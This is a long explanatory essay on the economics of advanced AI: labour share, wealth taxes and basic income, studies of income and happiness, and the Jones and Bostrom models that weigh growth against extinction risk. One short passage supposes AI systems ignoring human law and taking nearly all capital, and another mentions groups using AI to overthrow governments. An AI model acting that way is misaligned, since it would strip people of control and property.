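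Workers might also keep a large share because customers want a human to do the work. In an experiment that Imas describes, people bidding real money for an art print valued a unique one much more if a person had made it. When they learned that there were 500 copies, their bids for the human-made print fell sharply, while their bids for the AI-made one did not change. If patients similarly prefer to hear a diagnosis from a person, doctors could be well paid even after machines took over the rest of their work. Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast, also concludes that wages could rise while the labour share collapsed, if people kept paying each other for things they prefer a person to do.

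Trammell doubts that such work would keep the labour share high. Since 1400, people have invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. A Mongolian imagining abundance in 1400 might have expected people to tire of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. Imas accepts that new products could again keep the share spent on such work small, and says that economists lack the data on people's preferences needed to settle the question.

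### What universal comfort would cost

If incomes rose fifty-fold, everyone could live well even under extreme inequality. Dividing 2 percent of US national income equally would give every American today's average income. World income per person was about $14,700 in 2016, so a fifty-fold rise would bring it to $735,000. Giving everyone on Earth the 2016 American average of $53,000 would then take 7 percent of world income. Governments in rich countries already collect about a third of national income in tax.

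The writer Rudolf Laine gives an example that relies on charity instead. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, he calculates that after 16 doublings of American billionaires' wealth, 1 percent of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth $500,000. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly anything a person can.)

The arithmetic is correct. Sixteen doublings multiply wealth by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. American billionaires held $8.34 trillion in April 2026, according to vtmade's *Wealth Concentration* (2026), an anonymous data page. One percent of that is $83 billion, which would grow to about $5,500 trillion, or $660,000 for each of 8.3 billion people. The page's worldwide total for billionaires is higher than Gioino's $15.1 trillion. If Americans own the same proportion of Gioino's total, each person would receive about $507,000.

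But 16 doublings would multiply wealth about 65,000 times. A fifty-fold gain takes fewer than six doublings, and the same 1 percent would then give each person a single payment of about $500. Sixteen doublings would take 560 years at 2 percent annual growth, or 16 years if wealth doubled every year. If energy use grew in proportion to wealth, the world would then need about six times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Wealth might grow faster than energy use, or industry might move into space. Either way, a tax could make everyone comfortable long before a 1 percent donation could.

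Scott Alexander makes the charity argument more playfully in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so Alexander jokes that the worst outcome for an ordinary person is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. But nobody could enforce the pledge against someone that powerful.

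### Whether the powerful would share

Laine's main worry is political. He argues that since the industrial revolution, states have had selfish reasons to look after their people, because educated and prosperous workers made the state strong. A strike or a mutiny could also force a government to listen. If machines did the work and the fighting, governments would lose those reasons, and people would depend on their rulers' goodwill. Only about 13 percent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

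Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about countries that stay democratic. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard, and they would no longer need that incentive. Trammell and Ho (2026) observe in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that rich countries already support many people whose labour employers do not want, such as pensioners. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because pensioners are a minority and workers support them partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has yet seen a state in which almost everyone lives on such payments.

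Alexander thinks governments would quite likely step in, provided no company or small group uses AI to overthrow the government first. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he suggests that voters who now tolerate great fortunes for the sake of growth might feel differently about unemployed plutocrats who live forever.

All of these arguments assume that people stay in charge of the machines. Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel take for granted that property rights will survive and that humans will keep owning most of the capital. If AI systems could own property and invest better than people, they would end up with nearly all the capital. And if they ignored human law, owning shares would not protect anyone. But Mowshowitz agrees that if people keep control, a very small tax would be enough to make everyone materially rich.

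The transition could be harder than the final state. Taxes on employment provide about 67 percent of government revenue in the United States and 46 percent in Britain, according to Dorrell. If jobs disappeared quickly, governments would lose much of that money just as more people needed help. Engels' pause lasted sixty years, so even a generous settlement could come too late for many workers.

### Countries without an AI industry

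South Korea and Taiwan grew rich by combining imported machines with cheap local labour. Full automation would prevent other countries from doing the same, because investors would no longer need their labour. Trammell and Patel expect each country's relative income to stay roughly in proportion to the capital it starts with. Minerals and oil would help some countries, but even if the poorest ones owned every natural resource on Earth, they would at first receive only about 5 percent of world income. Foreigners own much of the poorest countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

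A poor country could grow very fast even if its income never rose relative to that of rich countries. Suppose it has a fiftieth as much capital per person as a rich country, can buy the same robots, and reinvests at the same rate. It is then between five and six doublings behind. If capital doubles every 2.2 to 3.5 years, as in the slower estimates of industrial growth, the poor country reaches any given level of wealth 12 to 20 years after the rich one, and its people could escape poverty within a generation.

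That depends on whether poor countries can get robots and investment. A country needs something to sell before it can buy its first robots, and richer countries could refuse to export them. Investors might also prefer to build elsewhere. If their own economies didn't grow, people in poor countries would need transfers from abroad, and voters have been much less willing to pay for foreigners than for fellow citizens. Rich governments now spend around 0.3 percent of national income on aid, far below the 7 percent of world income in the calculation above.

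### Ways of sharing the gains

Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give to ordinary people:

| Proposal | How it works | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | The government taxes firms or their owners and sends everyone cash | Private owners, subject to laws and taxes |
| Universal basic services | The government provides necessities such as housing, food and health care | Private owners, subject to laws and taxes |
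| Sovereign wealth fund | The state owns shares and pays out the dividends or spends them on services | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Each person receives shares and lives on the dividends | Citizens, as shareholders |

A basic income is the simplest to start and lets people decide what to buy. But a later government could cut the payments, and people with no other income would have little power to resist. Alaska's wealth fund already pays residents a yearly dividend, and Norway's helps fund public services. A fund keeps receiving dividends from a company that moves abroad, while a tax might no longer collect money from it. But a fund also gives whoever runs the state a great deal of economic power.

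Personal shares are harder for a government to take back. But they would do little for someone who lost a job next month, because a modest holding takes years to produce a useful income. Governments would also have to choose which shares to hand out. If they gave everyone stock in today's leading AI companies and a robot maker then captured the profits, people would have very little. A broad index fund reduces that risk but excludes private firms. People might also sell their shares and spend the money, so some proposals restrict sales.

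Trammell and Ho consider giving citizens switches that could turn off some of the machines, to replace the power to strike. They acknowledge that this would be extremely dangerous if done badly, and present it mainly to show how far the idea of control could go.

Each of these schemes needs money to start, and capital can move to wherever taxes are lowest. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its taxes, puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much capital as the other after roughly a decade if returns were 5 percent a year, and in less than a year if they were 100 percent. Land cannot move, but a tax on natural resources could not raise more than those resources earn. A tax on consumption would do less damage to investment, though the owners could keep accumulating capital and the power that comes with it. Governments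 would find it easier to agree on common taxes, or to buy shares for their citizens, before one country had grown rich enough to ignore the others.

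## Well-being studies on whether much richer people would be better off

If the gains did reach everyone, an ordinary person might one day have fifty times today's average income. To judge whether that would make people better off, researchers mostly ask people how happy or satisfied they are and compare the answers with their incomes. In almost every country, richer people report being happier or more satisfied. But countries whose economies grew quickly for decades have not clearly become happier by more than countries whose economies grew slowly, and economists have argued about this for fifty years.

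Some researchers ask people to evaluate their lives as a whole. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll, for example, ask people to imagine a ladder on which 0 is the worst possible life for them and 10 is the best, and to say where they stand. Other researchers ask how people feel now or felt yesterday. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, cite evidence that people's answers match how much they smile and how happy their friends think they are. But small changes in the order of questions in a long-running American survey led to large changes in reported happiness, so comparisons across decades need care.

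### Comparisons between countries and within them

Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared the average ladder scores of 155 countries with their GDP per capita. Each doubling of income went with a similar rise in the score, though the rise was larger among countries above $15,000 per person than among poorer ones. They found no sign of the "satiation point" that many economists had expected, an income beyond which people gain no further satisfaction.

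The pattern within countries was similar. In a 2007 Gallup poll of 1,014 Americans, 35 percent of people with household incomes below $10,000 a year called themselves very happy. That rose to 60 percent of people with household incomes between $100,000 and $150,000, and 100 percent of those above $500,000, though only eight people were in that top group. In 61 of 98 countries, satisfaction rose more steeply with income above $15,000 than below it.

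These comparisons cannot show how much of the difference money causes. Being cheerful and healthy may help people earn more, and rich countries usually also have better hospitals and more honest officials.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that rich Americans were happier than poor ones, yet Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. He concluded that "raising the incomes of all does not increase the happiness of all". The usual explanation is that people judge their incomes against other people's, and a raise that everyone gets doesn't move anyone ahead of the neighbours.

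The modern version of the paradox concerns long-run trends. Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, tested whether life satisfaction had grown faster in countries with faster economic growth, using every country with enough data. They found no significant relationship across 54 countries in the World and European Values Surveys, followed for 28 years on average, or across 96 countries in the Gallup data, followed for 14. Happiness does fall in recessions and recover afterwards, and they think critics mistake this short-run link for a lasting one.

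Stevenson and Wolfers argued that the earlier evidence was too thin to rule out a link between economic growth and happiness. They estimated that happiness rises with income over time about as steeply as it does between countries, though with a wide margin of error. Japan had been the most famous case of growth without rising happiness, but the Japanese government had changed the wording of its survey several times, and satisfaction mostly rose while the wording stayed the same. The United States is harder for them to explain, because income per person has more than doubled since the early 1970s but the share of Americans who call themselves very happy has not risen.

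The result also depends on which countries researchers include. In much of eastern Europe, surveys began only after the economic collapse that followed communism, so they recorded people during a recovery. Easterlin and O'Connor reasonably exclude these countries, and including them produces a significant link. But a link also appears in the Gallup data without them if researchers include countries with ten years of data as well as those with twelve, so the finding is rather fragile.

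The way Easterlin and O'Connor express their estimates makes them look tiny. A permanent rise of one percentage point in a country's growth rate would take 1,000 years to raise life satisfaction by one point according to the Values Surveys, or 500 years according to Gallup. But the almost universally accepted differences between rich and poor people look almost as slow in these terms. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2024), in *The Easterlin paradox at 50*, found that doubling a person's income goes with a rise of about 0.3 points on the ladder. At that rate, one percentage point of extra growth would take about 250 years to add a point.

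The long-run trend in the Gallup data is therefore about half as steep as the difference between individuals, and the trend in the Values Surveys is about a quarter as steep. The Gallup trends are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but this also makes them too imprecise to distinguish from roughly twice their size, so they do not rule out an effect as large as the difference between individuals.

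Oparina and colleagues also found that, after allowing for factors such as health and social support, income still had a significant effect on average well-being in poor countries but not in rich ones. The finding for rich countries may understate income's effect, because countries use some of their income to buy better health. O'Connor (2026), in a review also called *The Easterlin Paradox*, disputes the finding for poor countries, citing India, where life satisfaction stagnated despite rapid growth. O'Connor also cites evidence that growth is more likely to raise happiness where inequality is not rising and people continue to trust each other. If so, a fifty-fold gain that went mostly to the owners of machines might do little for average happiness, even if nobody's income fell.

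### Income and daily happiness

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 responses from Americans, who said whether they had felt things like enjoyment, worry and sadness for much of the previous day. Daily happiness rose with household income up to about $75,000 a year, a figure that became famous, and then levelled off, while people's evaluations of their lives kept rising.

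Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. Happiness rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income, both below and above $80,000. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, and collected 1.7 million answers on a sliding scale from "very bad" to "very good". Killingsworth suggested that the yes-or-no questions in earlier research had hidden the gains of better-off people, because more than 80 percent of their answers were as positive as the format allowed. His participants were not a random sample, though their incomes closely matched the national distribution.

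Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the app data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that both men had been partly right. Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people, happiness rises with income up to about $100,000 and then stops. For most people it continues to rise, and among the happiest 30 percent it seems to rise faster above $100,000 than below. The paper suggests that money does not relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement and depression.

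All these effects are small. Median happiness at an income of $250,000 was only about five points out of 100 higher than at $15,000. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* also cites studies of how Americans and Germans spend their days that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

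### Joining ordinary earners to millionaires

Few surveys include anyone with fifty times the average income. To cover richer people, Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared the life satisfaction of 33,269 working Americans with that of two wealthy groups from older studies: 2,129 millionaires, and 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, each worth more than $125 million.

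Average well-being on a scale from 1 to 7 was just above 4 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthy groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Robb Report gives an average of 4.6 for people who earned about $100,000, and CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness* gives a little over 5 for those who earned about $500,000. The difference in well-being between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the difference between people on middle and low incomes.

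The comparison is weaker than it looks because it joins separate surveys. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) reports that the millionaires lived in 17 countries and only a quarter were American. Their median income was between $100,000 and $150,000, so most were not high earners by the standards of the app study. They also answered a different question. Killingsworth's participants said how satisfied they were, from "not at all" to "extremely", while the millionaires said how much they agreed with the statement that they were satisfied. People tend to agree with statements, which could raise the millionaires' scores.

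Among the millionaires, average scores ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 across groups whose wealth ran from $1.5 million to $2.9 million at the bottom to more than $15 million at the top. If a large increase in wealth makes so little difference within one survey, some of the jump of nearly a full point between surveys probably comes from differences between the surveys.

HCPLive's *Cash and Contentment* (2004) reports the same average satisfaction, 5.8 out of 7, among the richest Americans, the Inuit in the Arctic, and Maasai herders in Kenya who had no electricity or running water.

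### A fifty-fold gain on the happiness scale

A fifty-fold gain is about 5.6 doublings of income, so multiplying a published slope per doubling by 5.6 gives a rough prediction of the change in well-being. The first row below uses the estimate by Oparina and colleagues, and the second uses the five-point gap in the app data. The last two rows convert the trends Easterlin and O'Connor estimated, neither of which differs significantly from zero.

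| Evidence | Scale | Gain per doubling | Gain from fifty times the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer and poorer individuals worldwide | 0–10 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Daily happiness of working Americans | 0–100 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Long-run national trends, Gallup | 0–10 | 0.14 | 0.8 |
| Long-run national trends, Values Surveys | 1–10 | 0.07 | 0.4 |

Americans have averaged about 6.7 on the ladder in recent years. On the first estimate, a fifty-fold rise in income would bring them to 8.3, well above the score of about 7.7 in Finland, which usually ranks first. That would be a large improvement for a whole country, but the gain in daily happiness looks less impressive. A fifty-fold rise is just under three fourfold rises, so by the headache comparison it would raise happiness on an average day by slightly less than a headache lowers it.

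A second fifty-fold gain would bring Americans to 9.9 on the ladder, and a third would take them past the top of the scale. Before then, either the line relating income to ladder scores flattens or people start to use the scale differently. Surveys with a top score therefore cannot show whether well-being itself has a limit, but models that weigh growth against extinction depend on an assumption about this.

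The bigger problem is that comparisons between people today mix income with rank. Someone with fifty times the average income also outranks nearly everyone else, and has the respect, influence and choice of homes that come with high rank. If everyone's income rose fifty-fold, nobody's rank would change. If two-thirds of the benefit of each doubling of income came from overtaking other people, the first row's gain of 1.6 points would shrink to about 0.5.

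Nobody knows how much of income's effect on satisfaction comes from comparison with others. Clark, Frijters and Shields, in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, treat such comparison as a leading explanation of the Easterlin paradox. Stevenson and Wolfers think its role is limited, because satisfaction rises with income about as steeply between countries as within them. If people mainly compared themselves with others in their own country, average satisfaction would differ less between rich and poor countries. But people may also compare themselves with foreigners, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides income.

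Higher income may affect positive and negative emotions differently. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. Higher absolute income and higher income relative to other people were both associated with fewer negative emotions, but only higher relative income was associated with more positive ones. If this holds elsewhere, raising everyone's income would reduce negative emotions more reliably than it would increase positive ones.

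### Getting used to wealth

Adaptation is people's tendency to get used to a change, so that its effect on how they feel fades. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study of lottery winners, which Donnelly and colleagues describe. The winners were no happier than people from the same areas who had not won, and they took less pleasure in ordinary activities such as watching television. But with only 22 winners, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

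In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a much larger study of Swedish lottery players, surveyed between five and 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Because the winners were random, this is good evidence that money itself raises life satisfaction. But a lottery winner also becomes richer relative to other people, so the study cannot show what would happen if everyone won.

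People might also change what they mean by their answers. Someone who rated their life a 7 in 1955 may have had a lower standard for a 7 than someone in 2005. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2026) tried to correct for this with old surveys in which Americans rated their past lives as well as their present ones. In their corrected data, American well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. This could explain much of the Easterlin paradox, if people remember the past accurately and don't make it gloomier to convince themselves that they have made progress.

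### Goods valued because others lack them

Some goods cannot become abundant for everyone. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods, meaning that their value to one person depends on how much other people have. A degree helps someone get a job partly because other applicants don't have one. A remote beach is pleasant because few people can reach it. Hirsch compared competing for such goods to a crowd standing on tiptoe, where people tire themselves without getting a better view.

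As material goods become cheaper, people can spend more of their money competing for positional ones, such as homes in central Paris. Technology cannot put everyone near the top of the same ranking, but it could help a little by giving people more things to excel at, as online games and amateur leagues do now.

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how much people care about their position relative to others by asking staff and students at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds. In the first they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the second they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would be poorer but ahead of others. Only about a fifth made the equivalent choice about weeks of holiday. These were hypothetical choices by an unusual group, but they suggest that if AI made everyone better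 off, people might gain more from extra free time than from higher income.

### Purpose without work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom examines a problem raised by having so much free time. If machines did all paid work, people could still achieve something by cooking, exercising, learning languages and raising children. Bostrom then imagines technology that removes even those reasons for effort. A drug could provide the benefits of exercise, a device could put a new language directly into the brain, and a robot could look after a child better than its parents.

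Bostrom thinks that much of what makes life good could survive this. People could still feel pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could also invent purposes, as golfers do when they choose a goal that requires hitting the ball to the hole with a club instead of carrying it there. Other people can supply purposes too. If a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, no machine can write it for you. The kind of purpose that nurses and parents have now, because someone will suffer if they don't act, seems harder to replace.

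The evidence on how people fare without jobs comes from societies in which most adults work. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost income can explain. But Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although their daily lives hardly changed. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from failing to do what others expect, and nobody would expect people to work in a fully automated economy. Among the millionaires, those who had earned their wealth were only slightly more satisfied than those who had inherited it or married into it.

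Losing control over their lives could matter more to people than losing work. In Killingsworth's 2021 data, people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74 percent of the link between income and happiness. He also says in Nautilus' *Does more money make us happier?* that higher earners report more meaningful lives. If money makes people happier mainly by giving them control, a large payment from a government or company they could not influence might do less for them than the same sum does now. But the 74 percent figure comes from correlations, and being happy may make people feel more in control.

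Bostrom also considers technology that would let people directly adjust their moods. They could then avoid adaptation, and the relationship between income and happiness in today's surveys would not predict how happy they were. This change would come from control over the brain, which people might achieve with or without a fifty-fold rise in income.

### Whether later people could rightly call our lives deprived

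Later people could be right to call our lives deprived even if they felt no happier than we do, because average satisfaction measures how living people feel about their lives and omits the years lost to early death. Maasai parents may be as satisfied as billionaires, for example, but that comparison leaves out children who died of malaria.

The Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven suggested multiplying average happiness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by life expectancy. If two countries both score 0.7 but people live to 50 in one and 80 in the other, the results are 35 and 56 happy years. By that measure, the rise in world life expectancy since 1900 would have more than doubled the happy years in an average life, even if average happiness had stayed the same.

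Between a fifth and a quarter of American adults have chronic pain. Someone with severe arthritis may learn to expect less and still rate their life a 7, even though their joints hurt as much as before. Easterlin thought people adapt less to changes in health than to changes in income, so better medicine might raise reported happiness as well as relieve pain.

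## Models that weigh the gains against the risk of extinction

Economists judge how much danger a large gain in income is worth by comparing what people would pay for another year of life with what they spend in that year. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* presents two models based on this comparison. Bostrom's more recent model starts from the life expectancy of people alive today.

### Jones's rule for when to stop

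In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption per person (what people spend on themselves) grow at a rate *g*. Each year of using it also brings a probability δ that everyone dies. A planner chooses how many years' worth of AI to use, *T*. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever:

consumption = *c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>

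chance of survival = *e*<sup>−δ*T*</sup>

Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being someone gets from a year of consuming *c*, and let death count as zero. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by *u*(*c*).

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction *g*. That adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to each survivor's yearly well-being, where *u*′(*c*) is the well-being from one extra dollar. It also brings a chance δ of losing all of *u*(*c*). The planner should continue while the gain is larger than the expected loss, and stop when

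*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing *u*(*c*) by the well-being from a dollar turns it into dollars, and then dividing by *c* turns that into a multiple of yearly spending. The number of people drops out because it scales the gain and the loss equally.

Jones estimates the value of a year of life today from the American value of a statistical life, about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000.

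If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk, *g*/δ, is 10. A year of life is initially worth 6 years of consumption, so the planner starts using the AI. As people get richer, extra spending matters less to them, and a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. The planner stops using the AI when a year of life is worth 10.

### The 55-fold gain and the one-in-three risk

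How much richer people get before that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard family of formulas:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ)

The number γ measures risk aversion. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of *c*, and well-being rises without limit as consumption grows. When γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed *ū*. Jones sets *ū* so that a year of life is worth 6 at today's average American consumption, defined as *c* = 1.

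With γ = 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*. This value reaches 10 when ln *c* reaches 4, which requires a 55-fold rise in consumption. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of surviving those years is *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

With γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/*c* and a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent above today's level. The planner stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2 percent risk.

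Jones calls the yearly risk in this example "completely made up", and the answer is extremely sensitive to it. If the risk is 2 percent a year, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should stop at once for any of these values of γ.

The rule also gives the highest yearly risk at which going as far as a fifty-fold gain makes sense. With γ = 1, that limit is about 1 percent. With γ = 2, it is 0.03 percent, or about one in 3,500, which adds up to 1.1 percent over the 39 years.

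Logarithmic utility also has the odd consequence that a safer technology would make extinction more likely. If the yearly risk fell from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the planner would run the AI for 140 years instead of 40, because they would always find a little more growth worth having, and the total risk would rise from 33 percent to 50 percent. This is a reason to doubt that logarithmic utility describes what people want at very high incomes.

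### Taking the whole risk at once

Jones's second model is more realistic about time. The danger comes once, when people adopt the AI, and the growth then continues indefinitely. The planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive in each future year, including people not yet born, and gives later years less weight. Adopting the AI is worthwhile if the risk is below

1 − (total well-being without AI) / (total well-being with AI)

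Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year after allowing for births. Deaths raise the effective discount rate to 2 percent, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 50 times its yearly amount.

With γ = 2, yearly well-being is 7 − 1/*c*. Over time, the 7 adds up to 7/0.02, or 350. The 1/*c* term shrinks as people get richer, so it subtracts less from that total when growth is faster. It subtracts 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, at 2 percent growth and 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, at 10 percent growth. At infinite consumption it subtracts nothing.

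| What happens if AI goes well | Total well-being | Highest one-time risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | – |
| Growth rises to 10% | 342 | 4.9% |
| Consumption becomes infinite at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| Growth stays at 2%, mortality halves | 438 | 26% |
| Growth rises to 10%, mortality halves | 458 | 29% |

(Jones does not report the case with halved mortality and ordinary growth, but it follows from the same formula.)

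With γ = 3, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 1.9 percent for fast growth, 2.6 percent for infinite consumption, and 26.5 percent for fast growth with halved mortality. With γ very close to 1, these limits rise to 35, 93 and 57 percent, respectively. If utility is exactly logarithmic, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

### Why longer life counts for more than wealth

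When γ is 2, an average American already has 6 of the 7 units of well-being that a year can provide. Infinite wealth could add only the last unit, and ordinary growth would gradually supply most of that anyway. Each extra year of life adds another 6 or 7 units, so halving mortality raises lifetime well-being far more than any amount of money could.

Jones also points out that mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, because from one person's point of view, cancer and an AI catastrophe both mean death. If AI cures enough diseases, it can lower a person's total chance of early death even though it adds a new cause of death.

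The planner's 29 percent is partly due to population growth, because the model keeps the birth rate constant and the population grows faster when fewer people die. To show that a high tolerance for risk doesn't depend on this faster growth, Jones imagines a world in which the same number of babies are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of life doubles the total years lived, so a planner who counts those years would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

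With γ = 2, Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. (The rate can be negative because it already allows for births.) The limit for infinite consumption then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If mortality also halves, the limit instead rises from 30 to 91 percent.

A slightly different birth rate would greatly change the 91 percent figure. With these numbers, the total discount rate is 0.55 percent a year without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the same yearly well-being counts for eleven times as much with AI.

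The model's main conclusion about wealth depends on the ceiling. If new goods keep raising that ceiling, as Trammell and Jones argue, extra income would justify more risk than the table shows.

### Forty years or 1,400

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares remaining lifespans with and without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to treatments that reversed ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

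Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. More generally, launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after launch, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are the quality of life before and after. If the treatments add only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the threshold falls to 33 percent. It rises to 67 percent if life also becomes twice as good.

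Bostrom compares the decision to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying during it but will die of the disease. The comparison depends on counting only people now alive, a moral choice that Bostrom makes for the sake of the analysis and does not defend as the whole truth.

The 97 percent threshold also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, each death rate in the formula rises by 0.03 and the threshold drops to 44 percent.

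Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Health economists have estimated how much less people value each added year than the one before. Bostrom uses a middle estimate, in which the value of a life rises with its length raised to the power 0.74. With that and the 3 percent discount rate, the threshold is about 35 percent, which is still a very high risk but far below 97 percent.

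### When to launch

Most governments and companies could wait while researchers made the technology safer, rather than having to choose between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year, but 2.5 percent of people die each year in the meantime.

Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

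(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which the risk is falling. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and the launch point is 18.6 percent. At that level, another year of waiting would lower the risk by roughly 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is also about 2 points.

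If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20 percent, the best delay is eight months, and if it starts at 5 percent, no delay is best.

Very fast and very slow safety research both favour launching early. If research removes 90 percent of the risk each year, the best delay for a launch with an initial risk of 50 percent is only 1.7 years, because the danger soon becomes small. If it removes 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because most people would die before the research reduced the risk much. Waits of several decades make sense only if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

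Discounting lengthens the best delay in this model because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. A discount rate of 3 percent a year raises the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. A better life after launch shortens the delay, but only up to a point. The delays below assume a 3 percent discount rate, a starting risk of 50 percent and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year. The last row shows the limit of Bostrom's formula.

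| Quality of life after launch, compared with today | Best delay |
|---|---|
| The same | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 4.1 years |
| Infinitely better | 3.6 years |

Once life after launch is much better than life today, people mainly want to live to see it. They can miss it by dying while they wait or by dying in a failed launch. Making life after launch even better increases the loss from either death in the same proportion, so it barely changes the balance between the two risks. Even if a fifty-fold rise in income made life fifty times better, it would justify launching hardly any sooner than a tenfold improvement would.

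Risk aversion over lifespan makes people more patient. When life becomes twice as good, it lengthens the delay from 6.7 years to 8.4.

### Why Bostrom favours speed and then a short pause

Safety research might not progress steadily. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the work, and then to slow as the easy problems run out. In the main scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first three or four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent after that.

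With these rates, the best pause after the system exists is usually between a few months and a few years. If the system is available now and research slows to 5 percent a year after the early burst, the best pause is 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent. That pause covers exactly the two fastest periods of progress and lowers the risk from 20 to about 10 percent, or from 50 to about 26 percent.

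Bostrom then lets the planner speed up the work that comes before the pause. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, safety research would remove 5 percent of the risk in each of those years, and launching today would carry a 50 percent risk. The best choice in the model is to build the system immediately if possible, then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Skipping the five years raises the risk at launch from about 20 to 26 percent, but the longer and better life starts earlier.

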